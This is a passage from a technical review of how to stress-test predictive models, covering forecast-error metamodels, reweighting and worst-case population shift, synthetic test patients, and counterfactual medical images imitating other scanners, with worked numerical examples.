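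The team should also not treat the score as a probability. If synthetic examples raise the share of large errors in the training data from 10% to 50%, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a real risk of about 10%. Andersen and colleagues found that resampling generally made predicted risks less accurate, even when the ranking of patients hardly changed.

### Comparing the metamodel with simpler signals

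The forecaster's recent errors could be used instead of a metamodel to predict large errors. Inácio and colleagues (2024) did not report a comparison of the two approaches, but the follow-up *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues, 2026) did. Its metamodel was trained to predict how each forecast's error would rank among the errors on the same series. It is meant to find difficult periods within a series, rather than difficult series as in MAST.

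They compared it with two simpler signals. One was how much the forecaster's recent errors had varied, and the other was the width of its prediction interval, the range in which it expects the true value to fall. The table shows the average SMAPE of the remaining forecasts, which a neural network called NHITS made for monthly tourism series. The researchers had trained the metamodel on another collection and adapted it with earlier tourism data. Without rejection, the SMAPE was 30.7%.

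| Share rejected | Metamodel | Variation in recent errors | Interval width | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 29.0% | 31.0% | 25.6% |
| 20% | 26.4% | 27.7% | 32.2% | 22.6% |
| 40% | 22.6% | 24.9% | 34.3% | 18.2% |

Rejecting the forecasts with the widest intervals increased the average error. The metamodel did best, but at 10% rejection it achieved less than half of the possible reduction in error. Using the variation in recent errors instead achieved a third of the possible reduction and required no second model. On quarterly series from the M1 competition, this simpler signal was slightly better than the metamodel at 10% rejection. The metamodel also ranked errors less well in a new collection until the researchers adapted it with data from that collection. It gives only a relative risk, with no guarantee about how large the remaining errors will be.

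A classifier's probabilities imply an estimate of its own loss. In *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, Gollakota, Gopalan and Karan (2025) proved that a second model, or metamodel, can improve on this estimate only if the probabilities are wrong for some identifiable group. For example, if a classifier gives "disease" a 70% probability, its expected log loss is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or 0.61. But if only half of the patients with that prediction at one clinic have the disease, their average loss is 0.78, which a metamodel could learn to predict. A successful metamodel for a classifier is therefore also a way of finding such groups.

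### Low linearity and the causes of error

Inácio and colleagues used Shapley values to see which features influenced MAST's metamodel. A Shapley value divides the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the features. For example, if the average predicted risk is 0.10, one series might get 0.30. The prediction for that series would be 0.20 based only on its linearity and 0.14 based only on its spikiness. Linearity adds 0.10 if it is considered first (0.20 − 0.10) and 0.16 if it is considered second (0.30 − 0.14), so its Shapley value is the average, 0.13. The same calculation gives 0.07 for spikiness, and the two values add up to the difference of 0.20.

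Linearity was the most influential feature on M3. High linearity lowered the predicted risk, and the researchers suggest that the forecaster may struggle with series that have low linearity. In the software they used, linearity is the coefficient of a straight line in the long-term trend, and it is negative when the series falls. A low value can mean either a steady decline or the absence of a straight trend, so it helps to plot the series with the lowest values before deciding what they have in common. The next most important feature was lumpiness, which measures how much the variability of a series changes from one period to another.

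Shapley values explain the metamodel's predictions, which are based on associations, so they may not show what causes the forecaster's errors. For example, series with low linearity might also be noisier, and the noise might cause the errors. In that case, changing the forecaster to handle trends better would achieve little. To test whether linearity affects the errors, a team could simulate series with the same noise but different trends and compare the errors.

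Some errors also come from the data rather than the forecaster. If admissions vary randomly, even a perfect forecaster can't predict them exactly. *Beyond Average Error through Oracle-Informed Stress Tests for Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) describes how to separate these two sources of error using simulated series. Because the researchers know the equation behind each series, they can calculate the error a perfect forecaster would make and attribute the rest to the forecaster being tested. They checked the method on cases where they knew what caused the extra error. When they increased the random shocks and left the predictable part unchanged, the method attributed all but 0.20% of the extra error to the data being harder to predict. When they removed the latest observation from a forecaster's input, it attributed all of the extra error to the forecaster.

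MAST can't make this distinction because the equations behind real series are unknown. A team can instead run several different forecasters on the series that the metamodel flags. If one does much better than the original forecaster, the original has a weakness that the team can fix.

### Comparing forecasters condition by condition

*ModelRadar* (Cerqueira, Roque and Soares, 2025) compares 24 forecasting methods on 75,797 monthly and quarterly series. It reports errors separately for each condition, and the conditions were chosen in advance, so it is a set of stratified tests and does not predict errors on individual series. NHITS had the lowest average error, but other methods did better under several conditions.

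| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| All series | NHITS best |
| Each method's worst 10% of series | NHITS best |
| First month or quarter of the forecast | Exponential smoothing (ETS) and Theta better than NHITS |
| Last month or quarter of the forecast | NHITS best |
| Series with a stable average level | Theta best |
| Unusual observations | ETS, Theta and a transformer network better than NHITS |
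| Series that are hard to forecast | Simple exponential smoothing best |

A hospital that only needs next month's admissions might do better with ETS or Theta, older statistical methods that fit each series separately, than with the overall winner. ETS came second overall but did poorly on its own worst 10% of series. LightGBM, the algorithm behind MAST's forecaster, ranked poorly overall but was second only to NHITS on its worst series.

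A team can check some of these conditions before making a forecast, such as how far ahead it needs to predict. It can identify unusual observations only afterwards, because Cerqueira and colleagues defined them as values outside a simple method's 99% prediction interval. The same is true of hard series, which were the ones on which a simple method had the largest errors. A metamodel could help by predicting which series will be hard, so that the team can send them to a different forecaster. The comparison is also limited, because about 95% of the series came from M4 and the differences between methods were often small.

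### Blood glucose forecasts

The choice of conditions matters for clinical time series. People with type 1 diabetes can use a sensor that measures glucose every five minutes and a pump that delivers insulin. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low glucose (hypoglycaemia), and a good forecast gives the patient time to eat something. In *From Prediction to Practice*, Namazi and Shakeri (2026) tested forecasters on data from four clinical trials. They set the alarms with a target of two false alarms per patient per day and counted the episodes of hypoglycaemia that each forecaster flagged at least 15 minutes ahead.

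On average, the forecasters caught 49.5% of episodes that began within 30 minutes after a bolus (a single larger dose of insulin), compared with 67.6% of other episodes. In a trial of children aged two to five, no forecaster caught more than 27.3% of the episodes after a bolus.

Average error was a poor guide to how well a forecaster gave these warnings. In one trial, the forecaster with the lowest average error, 22.0 mg/dL, caught 65.6% of the episodes after a bolus. A simpler linear forecaster with an average error of 23.1 mg/dL caught 86.6%, even though its glucose forecast ignores insulin. The trial had only 24 test patients, and the confidence intervals for these two percentages overlap widely, so the order could change in a larger trial. A metamodel for these forecasts would need the time since the last bolus as a feature, because a general description of the glucose curve might not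 reveal it.

Namazi and Shakeri also used a simulator to change the background insulin while keeping the virtual patient, past readings and future meals the same. Several forecasters predicted the wrong direction of change in glucose in more than 90% of cases. Automatic pumps deliver more insulin when glucose is high or rising, so a forecaster trained on their records can learn that more insulin goes with higher glucose. It can still forecast accurately while the pump behaves as usual, but using its predictions to choose a dose would be dangerous.

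## Simulating a change in the patient population

A hospital that plans to open a ward for older patients may want to know in advance how well its model will work on them. It can estimate this from its existing records by giving some patients more weight, searching for the least favourable plausible mix of patients, or generating artificial patients.

### Reweighting existing patients

Suppose a model predicts whether patients will die in hospital, and its test set has 1,000 patients, 100 of them over 80. The model is wrong about 16 of these 100 (16%) and 45 of the 900 younger patients (5%), so its overall error rate is 6.1%. The hospital expects half of its future patients to be over 80.

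Importance weighting estimates the future error rate by counting each existing patient more or less than once. The weight is

w(x) = q(x)/p(x),

where p(x) is how common patients with characteristics x are in the test set and q(x) is how common they will be in the new population. Patients over 80 get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and younger patients get 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The estimate is the weighted average Σwᵢℓᵢ/Σwᵢ, where ℓᵢ is 1 if the model errs on patient i and 0 if it doesn't. Here it is (5 × 16 + 0.556 × 45)/1,000, or 10.5%.

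With only two groups, a shortcut is to multiply the change in one group's share by the difference in error rates. The share of older patients rises by 40 percentage points and their error rate is 11 points higher, so the overall rate rises by 0.4 × 11 = 4.4 points. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) analyses the general case, where the effect depends on how much the group proportions change, how much the groups' error rates differ, and whether the change favours the groups with higher error rates. If the model had the same error rate for both age groups, a change in their proportions would not affect its overall error rate.

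Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because 100 patients now determine half of it. The effective sample size measures the loss:

n_eff = (Σw)²/Σw² = 1,000²/(100 × 5² + 900 × 0.556²) ≈ 360.

The 1,000 weighted patients provide about as much information as 360 patients drawn from the new population. This estimate is a rule of thumb that assumes errors vary equally in every group. In the example, the older patients have larger weights and more variable errors, so the standard error is 1.9 points instead of the 1.6 that 360 patients would give. The 95% interval runs from about 7% to 14%.

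If only 10 of the 1,000 patients were over 80, each of those 10 would have a weight of 50 and the effective sample size would be about 40. If none were over 80, p(x) would be zero for that group and the weight would be undefined, so weighting can't show how a model performs on a type of patient missing from the data.

Some teams resample instead, keeping each patient with a probability proportional to the weight. In the example, they would keep all 100 older patients and one in nine of the younger ones, or 200 in total. They could keep drawing until they had 1,000 again, but most of those would be copies, and treating copies as separate patients makes confidence intervals too narrow.

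Real populations differ in many characteristics at once. A team that has patient records from the new hospital, even without outcomes, can train a classifier to predict which hospital each patient came from. If both hospitals supply equally many records and the classifier gives a patient an 80% chance of coming from the new one, that patient's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. *Establishment of a risk prediction model for hydrocephalus*, a study of newborns with meningitis, used such weights in the opposite direction, to make an outside hospital's patients resemble the training patients. The weighting greatly reduced the differences between the two groups but did not remove them all. A team should therefore compare the weighted averages of the main characteristics with those of the target population before relying on the result.

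### The worst plausible shift

Importance weighting requires a forecast of the new population. Without one, a team can ask how bad the error rate could get if the population changed by no more than a certain amount.

Suppose three groups make up 50%, 30% and 20% of patients, and the model's error rates on them are 2%, 6% and 20%. The average is 6.8%. The worst half of the patients consists of the two groups with the higher error rates, and its error rate is

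(0.3 × 6% + 0.2 × 20%)/0.5 = 11.6%.

This is also the highest error rate possible in any population where no group has more than twice its present share. If groups can grow to as much as five times their present share, the highest possible error rate is that of the worst fifth of patients, which is 20%. The team therefore considers a larger shift when it uses a smaller subsample.

An unrestricted search can combine changes that have nothing to do with each other. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, let the team choose what may change. The team sorts the variables into a set Z whose distribution stays fixed, a set W whose distribution given Z may change, and the remaining variables V. The data distribution is then

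P(V | W, Z) × P(W | Z) × P(Z),

and the method replaces only the middle factor with a new one, Q(W | Z).

In the next example, each of the four groups contains a quarter of the patients. The table shows the model's error rates.

| Age | Blood test ordered | No blood test |
|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 2% | 4% |
| 65 or over | 6% | 20% |

If age and testing can both change, the worst half is everyone aged 65 or over, with an error rate of 13%. If only testing can change, the worst half is the untested patients in both age groups, with an error rate of 12%. The 13% applies to a hospital with much older patients, and the 12% to a hospital that sees the same patients but orders fewer tests.

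To find the worst subsample, the method needs each patient's expected loss given W and Z. It can't use the actual loss, because the worst half would then include every patient the model got wrong, and the error rate would double. When there are only a few groups, the average loss in each group is enough. With many variables, the team has to train a second model to predict the loss. Such models learn slowly and smooth out extremes, so putting their predictions directly into the formula biases the result.

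Subbaswamy and colleagues designed a debiased estimator to correct this:

1. Split the test data into several parts.
2. For each part, use the other parts to train a model μ̂ that predicts the loss. Also estimate a threshold η̂ for each value of Z, so that the chosen share of patients, s, lies above it.
3. Apply both to the patients in the part left out. Set hᵢ = 1 for patients above the threshold and 0 for the rest.
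4. Average the following quantity over all patients, counting (μ̂ᵢ − η̂ᵢ)₊ as zero when it is negative:

η̂ᵢ + (μ̂ᵢ − η̂ᵢ)₊/s + hᵢ(ℓᵢ − μ̂ᵢ)/s.

The last term replaces the predicted loss of the selected patients with their actual loss. If the threshold selects exactly the share s at every value of Z, the formula reduces to the average actual loss of the patients the second model picks, so their real outcomes determine the error rate. Under the researchers' assumptions, the estimate gains precision with more data as quickly as an ordinary average does, and it has a valid confidence interval.

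The researchers tested the method on a model that diagnoses sepsis, using records of 278,947 emergency visits to Hospital A. They evaluated the model on 10,000 patients held out from training. They kept demographics and disease status fixed and let the ordering of a laboratory test vary. Hospital A ordered the test for 11% of patients. In the worst 39% of the evaluation sample, the rate was 23%, the same as at Hospital B, which belongs to the same network and has similar patients. The model's actual accuracy at Hospital B was lower than at Hospital A, but close to the estimated worst case for that subsample and well inside the 95% interval.

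The result is encouraging but is based on one hospital. The worst-case estimate is a lower limit on accuracy, so the model could have been much more accurate at Hospital B without contradicting it. Accuracy is also a poor measure here because only 2.1% of the patients had sepsis, so a model that never diagnosed it would be 97.9% accurate. The method works with other losses, so a team could choose one that penalises missed cases more heavily.

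The worst subsamples also helped to explain the failures, because the link between having sepsis and having the test weakened as the subsamples got smaller. Subbaswamy and colleagues concluded that the model would do worse in hospitals that test widely instead of selectively, although doubling the ordering rate reduced accuracy only slightly. A second model, which they trained to withstand changes in test ordering, did significantly better than the first only when the subsample contained a tenth of the patients or fewer.

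Estimating the worst case for small subsamples takes a lot of data. The estimate can also be too low, because the second model may smooth out a rare group's high loss. A shift in the records also may not correspond to a change in hospital policy. For example, suppose doctors order a test for patients who look ill, but nobody records how ill they look. Giving more weight to tested patients then simulates a sicker population, not the same patients getting more tests.

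Even with some variables fixed, the worst case can be absurd. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) gives an example in which the worst policy is to test every healthy patient and no sick ones. To avoid such cases, the paper describes the shift with a few numbers, such as the change in testing rates among healthy and among sick patients, and searches only within realistic limits, which someone with clinical knowledge has to set.

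### Generating synthetic test patients

Both methods above struggle when the patients who matter are few. Van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, proposed generating more of them. Their method is called 3S Testing, for "Synthetic data for Subgroup and Shift Testing", and it works on tables of data such as patient records:

1. Train a conditional generator on the real test set. This is a model that produces artificial rows with chosen values in some columns, for example women over 75.
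2. To test a subgroup, generate many rows with its attributes. To test a shift, draw the changed columns from the new distribution and let the generator fill in the others. If the new hospital's ages average 70, draw ages around 70 and generate the diagnosis, blood results and outcome for each.
3. Run the model under test on these rows and compute its score.
4. Repeat with several generators that start from different random values.

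The main experiments used CTGAN, in which one neural network generates rows and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. If K generators give scores A₁, …, A_K, the final estimate is their mean, with an interval of plus or minus two standard deviations of the scores.

The researchers used five datasets, which covered income, Covid-19, serious illness, bank accounts and drug use. They trained each generator on a small test set and compared the estimates from its synthetic data with the model's performance on a much larger set of real cases. For small subgroups, such as ethnic minorities, these estimates were generally more accurate than those from the small test set. For combinations of two attributes in the income data, the average error was 11.9 percentage points with synthetic data and 20.3 with the small test set.

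An error of 11.9 points is still large, since a group with a true accuracy of 85% could appear to have 73%. The error of 20.3 points is also puzzling, because the researchers left out combinations with fewer than 100 people. With at least 100, chance differences between samples should cause an average error of no more than about 4 points. Something else must have contributed, so the comparison is weak evidence that synthetic data solve the problem of small samples.

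Van Breugel and colleagues tested the intervals on 20 random splits of each dataset. With 5 or 10 generators, the intervals were narrower than those from repeatedly resampling the real test set, but contained the true performance more often. When a subgroup had fewer than 10 real cases, the intervals were 10 to 20 points wide, which should prompt a team to collect more data.

To test a shift between countries, the researchers trained prostate cancer models and a generator on American patients and estimated the models' accuracy on British patients. The only British data they gave the generator were the distributions of a few characteristics. In a similar test, they used Covid-19 patients from southern Brazil to estimate accuracy in the north. The table shows the average error of the estimates, in percentage points.

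| Method | US to UK | South to north Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| 3S Testing | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Original test set, unadjusted | 25.8 | 22.6 |
| Original test set, resampled to match the new population | 18.0 | 14.2 |
| Importance weighting | 21.5 | 17.8 |
| Difference in the model's average confidence (DOC) | 20.1 | 16.3 |
| Share of predictions above a confidence threshold (ATC) | 24.9 | 19.0 |

The last three methods used full patient records from the new population, but not their outcomes, and still did much worse than 3S Testing. Van Breugel and colleagues suggest that these methods suit neural networks better than other models because they rely on predicted probabilities. The British results do not fit this explanation, because 3S Testing was also far better for the neural network there, with an error of 0.9 points against 11.6 to 14.0. In Brazil, however, 3S Testing had an error of 17.8 points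 for the neural network, compared with 3.3 for the confidence threshold.

The cancer experiment was also easier than real use. In the American data 94% of patients survived, but the researchers selected patients so that exactly half in each country had died. This removed any difference in death rates between the countries, which a real hospital would have to deal with.

*ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of methods for predicting performance on new data, found that confidence-based methods also fail when groups differ in a misleading feature that strongly correlates with the answer. A model that relies on such a feature can be confident and wrong. The failure did not appear when the researchers formed groups without this correlation.

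### How synthetic data can reduce variance or add bias

A generator trained on 1,000 patients contains no information beyond those patients and the assumptions in its design. It can still give a better estimate for a small subgroup by using data from the other patients. If high blood pressure raises the risk of death by a similar amount at every age, the generator can learn that relationship mostly from younger patients and apply it to the few older ones. The estimate then depends less on which older patients happened to be in the test set, but it will be wrong if blood pressure affects older patients differently.

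The typical error of an estimate is √(bias² + variance). If a model is 80% accurate, an estimate of its accuracy from 20 real patients has no bias and a standard error of 8.9 points. Suppose a generator's estimates are off by 3 points on average and vary by 2 points from one test set to another. Their typical error is √(3² + 2²) = 3.6 points, much lower than with the 20 patients. With 400 real patients, the standard error falls to 2 points, so the real data are better. If the generator's bias is 10 points, its typical error is 10.2 points, worse than with only 20 patients. Generating a million rows instead of a thousand doesn't reduce the bias.

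Van Breugel and colleagues found a bias of this kind in their results. In the income data, the estimate of the model's accuracy from their best generator was off by 17.6 points for a racial group that made up 9% of people, and it hardly varied between runs (± 0.3). For a group that made up only 1%, the error was about 1 point. The test set held roughly 190 people from the 9% group. If the model's accuracy on them was 85%, simply averaging its results on them would have given an estimate with a standard error of only 2.6 points.

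Comparing the generators in an ensemble can't reveal a bias they all share. If several generators gave estimates that agreed to within 0.3 points but were all wrong by 17.6, the interval would be about 1 point wide and would not contain the true score. A team can check for this by generating cases for a large subgroup and comparing the estimate with the score on real cases. If the two differ widely, the team has good reason to stop, though a close match doesn't guarantee accurate estimates for small subgroups.

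Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, found large biases in synthetic estimates even for whole datasets. On bank marketing data, the true error rates of eight classifiers ranged from 9.4% to 11.7%, but the estimates from synthetic data were 1.7 to 2.6 times as high. For one classifier with a true error rate of 9.7%, the estimate was 18.4% in one experiment and 14.3% in another, although both used the same type of generator. Within each experiment, the estimate varied by 0.1 percentage points or less. A shortage of data doesn't explain this, because the researchers had trained the generator on the same large set of real cases that they used to calculate the true error rates. On census data, the synthetic estimates were much closer, and for one classifier the estimated and true rates were both 21.0%.

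Their alternative generates many cases near the real test cases and selects those that give the highest lower bound on the error rate. For a classifier with a true error rate of 10.8% on the bank data, the bound was 10.5%, while plain synthetic data gave 18.9%. A lower bound can show that a model is too inaccurate to use, but not that it is safe, because the true error rate may be much higher.

### Synthetic intensive care records

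In *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to hourly intensive care measurements. They divided patients in MIMIC-III and eICU into 32 subgroups by age, sex and ethnicity. For each subgroup, they treated the AUC on 80% of its patients as the true value. They compared two estimates of it, one from the remaining 20% and one from synthetic patients.

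| Dataset and prediction | Average AUC error, small real sample | Average AUC error, synthetic patients | Subgroups where synthetic was closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, death | 0.075 | 0.050 | 76% |
| eICU, stay over three days | 0.044 | 0.028 | 72% |
| MIMIC-III, death | 0.142 | 0.081 | 84% |
| MIMIC-III, stay over three days | 0.067 | 0.042 | 76% |

The comparison favours the synthetic patients, because the researchers had trained the generator on all the patients in these subgroups, including the 80% used to calculate the true value. A hospital with that many real patients could test its model on them directly. The experiment doesn't show what would have happened if the researchers had trained the generator on only the small sample. The evaluation of 3S Testing was stricter, because its generators were never trained on the cases used to calculate the true performance.

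Ibrahim and colleagues also found that synthetic data can be good for training a model but less good for testing one. With one generator, models trained on synthetic records lost only 0.003 in AUC when tested on real patients. When the researchers used the synthetic records to test models trained on real patients, the AUC was off by 0.019. They explain that generators tend to smooth the data and average out rare patterns. This is a serious fault for a stress test, because those patterns may be the ones that cause failures.

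Simulated data may also match real data on ranking performance but not on other measures. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) reports that generated images gave almost the same AUC as real ones, but precision and other scores that depend on the alert threshold were off by 1.8 to 3.5 points.

### What the critics recommend

*Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) covers the use of synthetic data for sharing records, training models and estimating statistics. It argues that a generator trained only on a developer's own data can't add information about a population that differs from the one in those data, and that the generator reproduces the data's gaps and biases and may amplify them. The argument concerns training, but it applies equally to a test set. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in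 Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) also warns that synthetic data that faithfully match the real data reproduce their biases, and that analysing synthetic records as if they were real produces badly miscalibrated confidence intervals.

A team simulates a new hospital's patients when it has too little data from real ones, but it needs real patients from that hospital to check whether the synthetic ones give the right answer. Kulynych and colleagues point out that the team may need only hundreds of real patients to check a model, compared with thousands to train one.

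A small real sample can also correct an estimate directly. Prediction-powered inference combines a few cases that have known outcomes with many that don't. Suppose a hospital has 5,000 new patients without outcomes and 200 with them, and a second model predicts how likely the tested model is to err on each. The average predicted error rate is 8% for the 5,000 and 9% for the 200. The tested model's real error rate on the 200 is 12%, so the predictions were 3 percentage points too low, and the corrected estimate is 8% + 3% = 11%. This correction removes the bias, much as the last term of the debiased estimator does, and the method gives valid confidence intervals. Accurate predictions narrow the intervals, but the method brings little benefit if the predictions are poor. It works for averages and some other statistics. It needs real new patients, and most methods of this kind don't apply to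 wholly synthetic records.

### When a treatment changes

Importance weighting, the worst-case method and 3S Testing all change some part of the population and assume that the rest still depends on it in the same way. When a team changes only the age distribution, it assumes that 85-year-olds in the new hospital resemble those in the old one, receive similar care and die at the same rate.

A new treatment can break this assumption. In the first example, the model was wrong about 16 of 100 patients over 80. Suppose it predicted death for 40 of them, of whom 30 died, and survival for 60, of whom 6 died. A new treatment then halves deaths in this age group. Among 100 similar patients, 15 of the 40 predicted to die now die, as do 3 of the 60 predicted to survive. The model therefore makes 28 errors, 25 of which are false alarms.

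If half of the hospital's patients are over 80 and the error rate for younger patients is still 5%, the overall error rate is 16.5%. Importance weighting gave an estimate of 10.5%. Even if every patient were over 80, the most extreme change in age, its estimate would be 16%. A generator trained on the old records would still produce patients over 80 who die at the rate found in those records.

A similar problem may have affected a radiotherapy model. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* tested a model that predicts lung inflammation after radiotherapy on 100 patients from outside the group used to develop it. The AUC was 0.718, about the same as in the original patients (0.708), but the predicted risks were much too high. Based on the reported shift, a patient with a predicted risk of 50% had a real risk of roughly 26%. If the new patients had differed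 only in the characteristics that the model uses, a well-calibrated model should have stayed well calibrated. Other differences, such as unrecorded ones in the patients or their care, could explain the gap, but 100 patients are too few to establish the cause.

If a team knows that a treatment will change, it can include the change in the simulation, for example by halving the deaths among older patients before computing the error rate. The team can also test the procedure on its own records by using patients from 2023 to estimate how the model would do on the 2025 mix of patients, then comparing the estimate with the model's actual performance that year. A large gap means that something other than the simulated characteristics changed.

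## Altering medical images to imitate other scanners and patients

To test how a model will handle a new scanner, a tester has to alter old X-rays. Giving them more or less weight can't show this, because none of them came from that scanner. The simplest way to alter them is to blur them or change their brightness. A newer way is to train a generator to redraw each image as another scanner would have produced it.

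### Simple changes at rising severity

*Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification* (Islam, Li and Glocker, 2023) applied five simple changes to chest X-rays and skin photographs, each at six levels of severity. In the table, x is a pixel's brightness, from 0 for black to 1 for white. The settings shown are those Stammel and colleagues later used.

| Change | New value of the pixel | Setting and effect |
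|---|---|---|
| Gamma correction | x^γ | γ = 1.7 darkens mid-grey from 0.5 to 0.31 |
| Contrast | m + c(x − m), where m is the image's average brightness | c = 1.7 moves 0.6 to 0.67 if m is 0.5 |
| Brightness | bx, cut off at 1 | b = 1.5 turns every pixel above 0.67 white |
| Sharpness | v + k(x − v), where v is the average around the pixel | k = 2.5 moves 0.6 to 0.75 if v is 0.5 |
| Gaussian blur | Weighted average of the pixel and its neighbours | σ = 1.5 pixels sets how far the averaging spreads |

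The X-ray models were trained on 76,205 images from CheXpert, a public American dataset. Altering the images barely changed the models' AUC in most cases. But at a fixed alert threshold, the shares of sick and healthy patients they flagged often rose or fell together.

AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so it stays the same if darker images lower every patient's score by 0.1. However, patients who were just above the threshold would no longer trigger an alert. A tester should therefore report the AUC along with the sensitivity and false alarm rate at the threshold the clinic will use.

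Vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, gave steadier results than older convolutional networks. Much of that advantage depended on earlier training on everyday photographs, without which the transformer was far less robust. Islam and colleagues also retrained models on X-rays with altered gamma, contrast and brightness. This made the convolutional network steadier, particularly against the same kinds of change. A model may therefore do well on a perturbation only because its developers trained it on that perturbation.

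### Reading a curve of performance against severity

Testing at several severities produces a curve. The invented figures below show the sensitivity of two models as blur increases.

| Severity of blur | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92% | 91% | 90% | 88% | 70% | 50% |
| Model B | 89% | 87% | 85% | 83% | 81% | 79% |

Model B has the higher average accuracy over severities 1 to 5 (83% against 78%), but model A has the higher average over severities 1 to 3 (90% against 85%). The choice depends on how blurred the clinic's images are, which the curve doesn't show. The team can measure the sharpness of some images from the clinic, or ask a specialist at what severity the altered images become unreadable. Model A's accuracy also falls suddenly after severity 3, so a clinic close to that point could lose a lot of accuracy after a small change in equipment.

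*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) found such a crossing when it tested more than 40 classifiers on generated pictures of everyday objects, adding snow, fog or an artistic style in gradual steps. As the pictures became more like paintings, one transformer went from losing the least accuracy among the compared models to losing the most.

Dünkel and colleagues also recorded each picture's failure point, the lowest severity at which the classifier got it wrong. Failures built up gradually as snow increased, but most failures under the cartoon style came at about the same severity. At high severities some pictures no longer showed the object, and accuracy looked much worse until the researchers filtered those pictures out. With medical images, too, a steep drop in accuracy at the highest severities may mean that the alteration has erased the signs of disease.

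### Why simple changes can mislead

The best evidence in favour of simple changes comes from research on driving images. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car and so on. Models that scored well on artificially altered scenes generally also scored well on real scenes in bad weather or at night, with a correlation of 0.759.

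The correlations for individual conditions varied much more. Performance in artificial and real snow had a correlation of 0.867, but for fog it was only 0.349. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better (0.680) than artificial fog did. Artificial snow predicted performance well even though it didn't look much like real snow, so appearance is a poor guide to whether a perturbation will work. The correlation for night scenes was only 0.270, which is unsurprising because the researchers used a change that makes pictures lighter.

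Even the overall figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Agnihotri and colleagues correlated the models' scores rather than the drops in those scores. A generally better model tends to score higher on both sets of scenes, so the scores correlate even if the artificial change has little in common with bad weather. They also chose the middle of five severities, because earlier work had found the lowest too weak and the highest too strong. Stammel and colleagues likewise had no firm basis for choosing a severity, and they add that the right one probably differs between perturbations, datasets and models.

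Real scanners differ in ways that five simple changes don't cover. In *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output*, Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) collected the settings of 498 breast X-ray machines in the UK. They found seven models, each running between two and seven versions of its software. Siemens machines used between 80% and 150% of the standard radiation dose, and some worked without the grid that blocks scattered X-rays. One screening centre appeared to have custom image processing. These settings can change noise, sharpness and contrast together, and by different amounts in different parts of the breast.

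Very small changes to an image may also matter. Mackenzie and colleagues cite a study in which a software upgrade made a hardly visible change to the sharpness of breast images, and the AI system began to recall about four times as many women. A sharpness test might have caught this fault, but only if the tester had measured the recall rate and had not dismissed such a small change as harmless.

### How to generate a counterfactual image

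Stammel and colleagues replace these hand-made changes with changes learned from real images. Their method is meant to show how the same patient's chest would look if another scanner had recorded it. It starts from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. For chest X-rays, the scanner and the patient's recorded sex each have an arrow to the image, but there is no arrow between them. For breast images, the only arrow runs from the scanner to the image.

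The generator is a variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. An encoder summarises an image x as a set of numbers z, called latent variables, and a decoder rebuilds the image from z and the recorded attributes s. In its simplest form, training maximises

E[log p(x | z, s)] − β × KL(q(z | x, s) ‖ p(z)).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, weighted by β, penalises latent variables whose distribution q is far from a standard distribution p. The decoder receives the scanner's name separately, so z needs to hold less information about the scanner's look. Stammel and colleagues used a hierarchical version with several layers of latent variables.

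With a trained generator, a tester can change the scanner as follows:

1. Encode the original image x together with its true scanner s to obtain z.
2. Replace s with the other scanner, s′, and leave z alone.
3. Decode z with s′ to obtain the counterfactual image x̂.
4. Give x̂ the original diagnosis, run the model under test on it, and compare the score with the score on the original images.

The tester can simulate two changes at once, such as a different scanner and a different recorded sex, by replacing both attributes in step 2. Step 4 assumes that the altered image still shows the disease.

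### How closely simulated losses followed real ones

Stammel and colleagues trained classifiers to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from PadChest, a public collection of more than 160,000 images. They trained each classifier on images from one manufacturer's machines, Philips or IDC, and tested it on images from the other. For each training manufacturer, they used three network designs and three random seeds per design to allow for underspecification, which made 18 classifiers in total.

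The researchers tested each classifier on three sets of images: ordinary images from its own manufacturer, generated images in the style of the other manufacturer, and real images from the other manufacturer. They chose the third set to match the first in its proportions of pneumonia and of each age group. Otherwise a difference in patients could have looked like an effect of the scanner.

The researchers repeated the experiment on EMBED, a collection of breast X-rays. Nine classifiers were trained to sort breasts into four levels of density using images from one type of scanner. Each was then tested on images from three other types, giving 27 comparisons.

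Two measures show how well the simulation did. Let aᵢ be the simulated change in a classifier's score and bᵢ the real change. Pearson's correlation is

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²),

where ā and b̄ are the averages. It is 1 when the pairs lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The mean absolute error is the average size of the gap, (1/N) × Σ|aᵢ − bᵢ|. A tester needs both. If the real losses are 2, 4 and 6 points and the simulated ones are 1, 2 and 3, r is a perfect 1, but every loss is twice as large as predicted and the mean absolute error is 2 points.

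The table also gives Kendall's τ, which is the share of all pairs of results that the simulation puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order.

| Change | r, generated images | r, best simple change | τ, generated images | τ, best simple change | Direction correct, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, scanner | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 100% |
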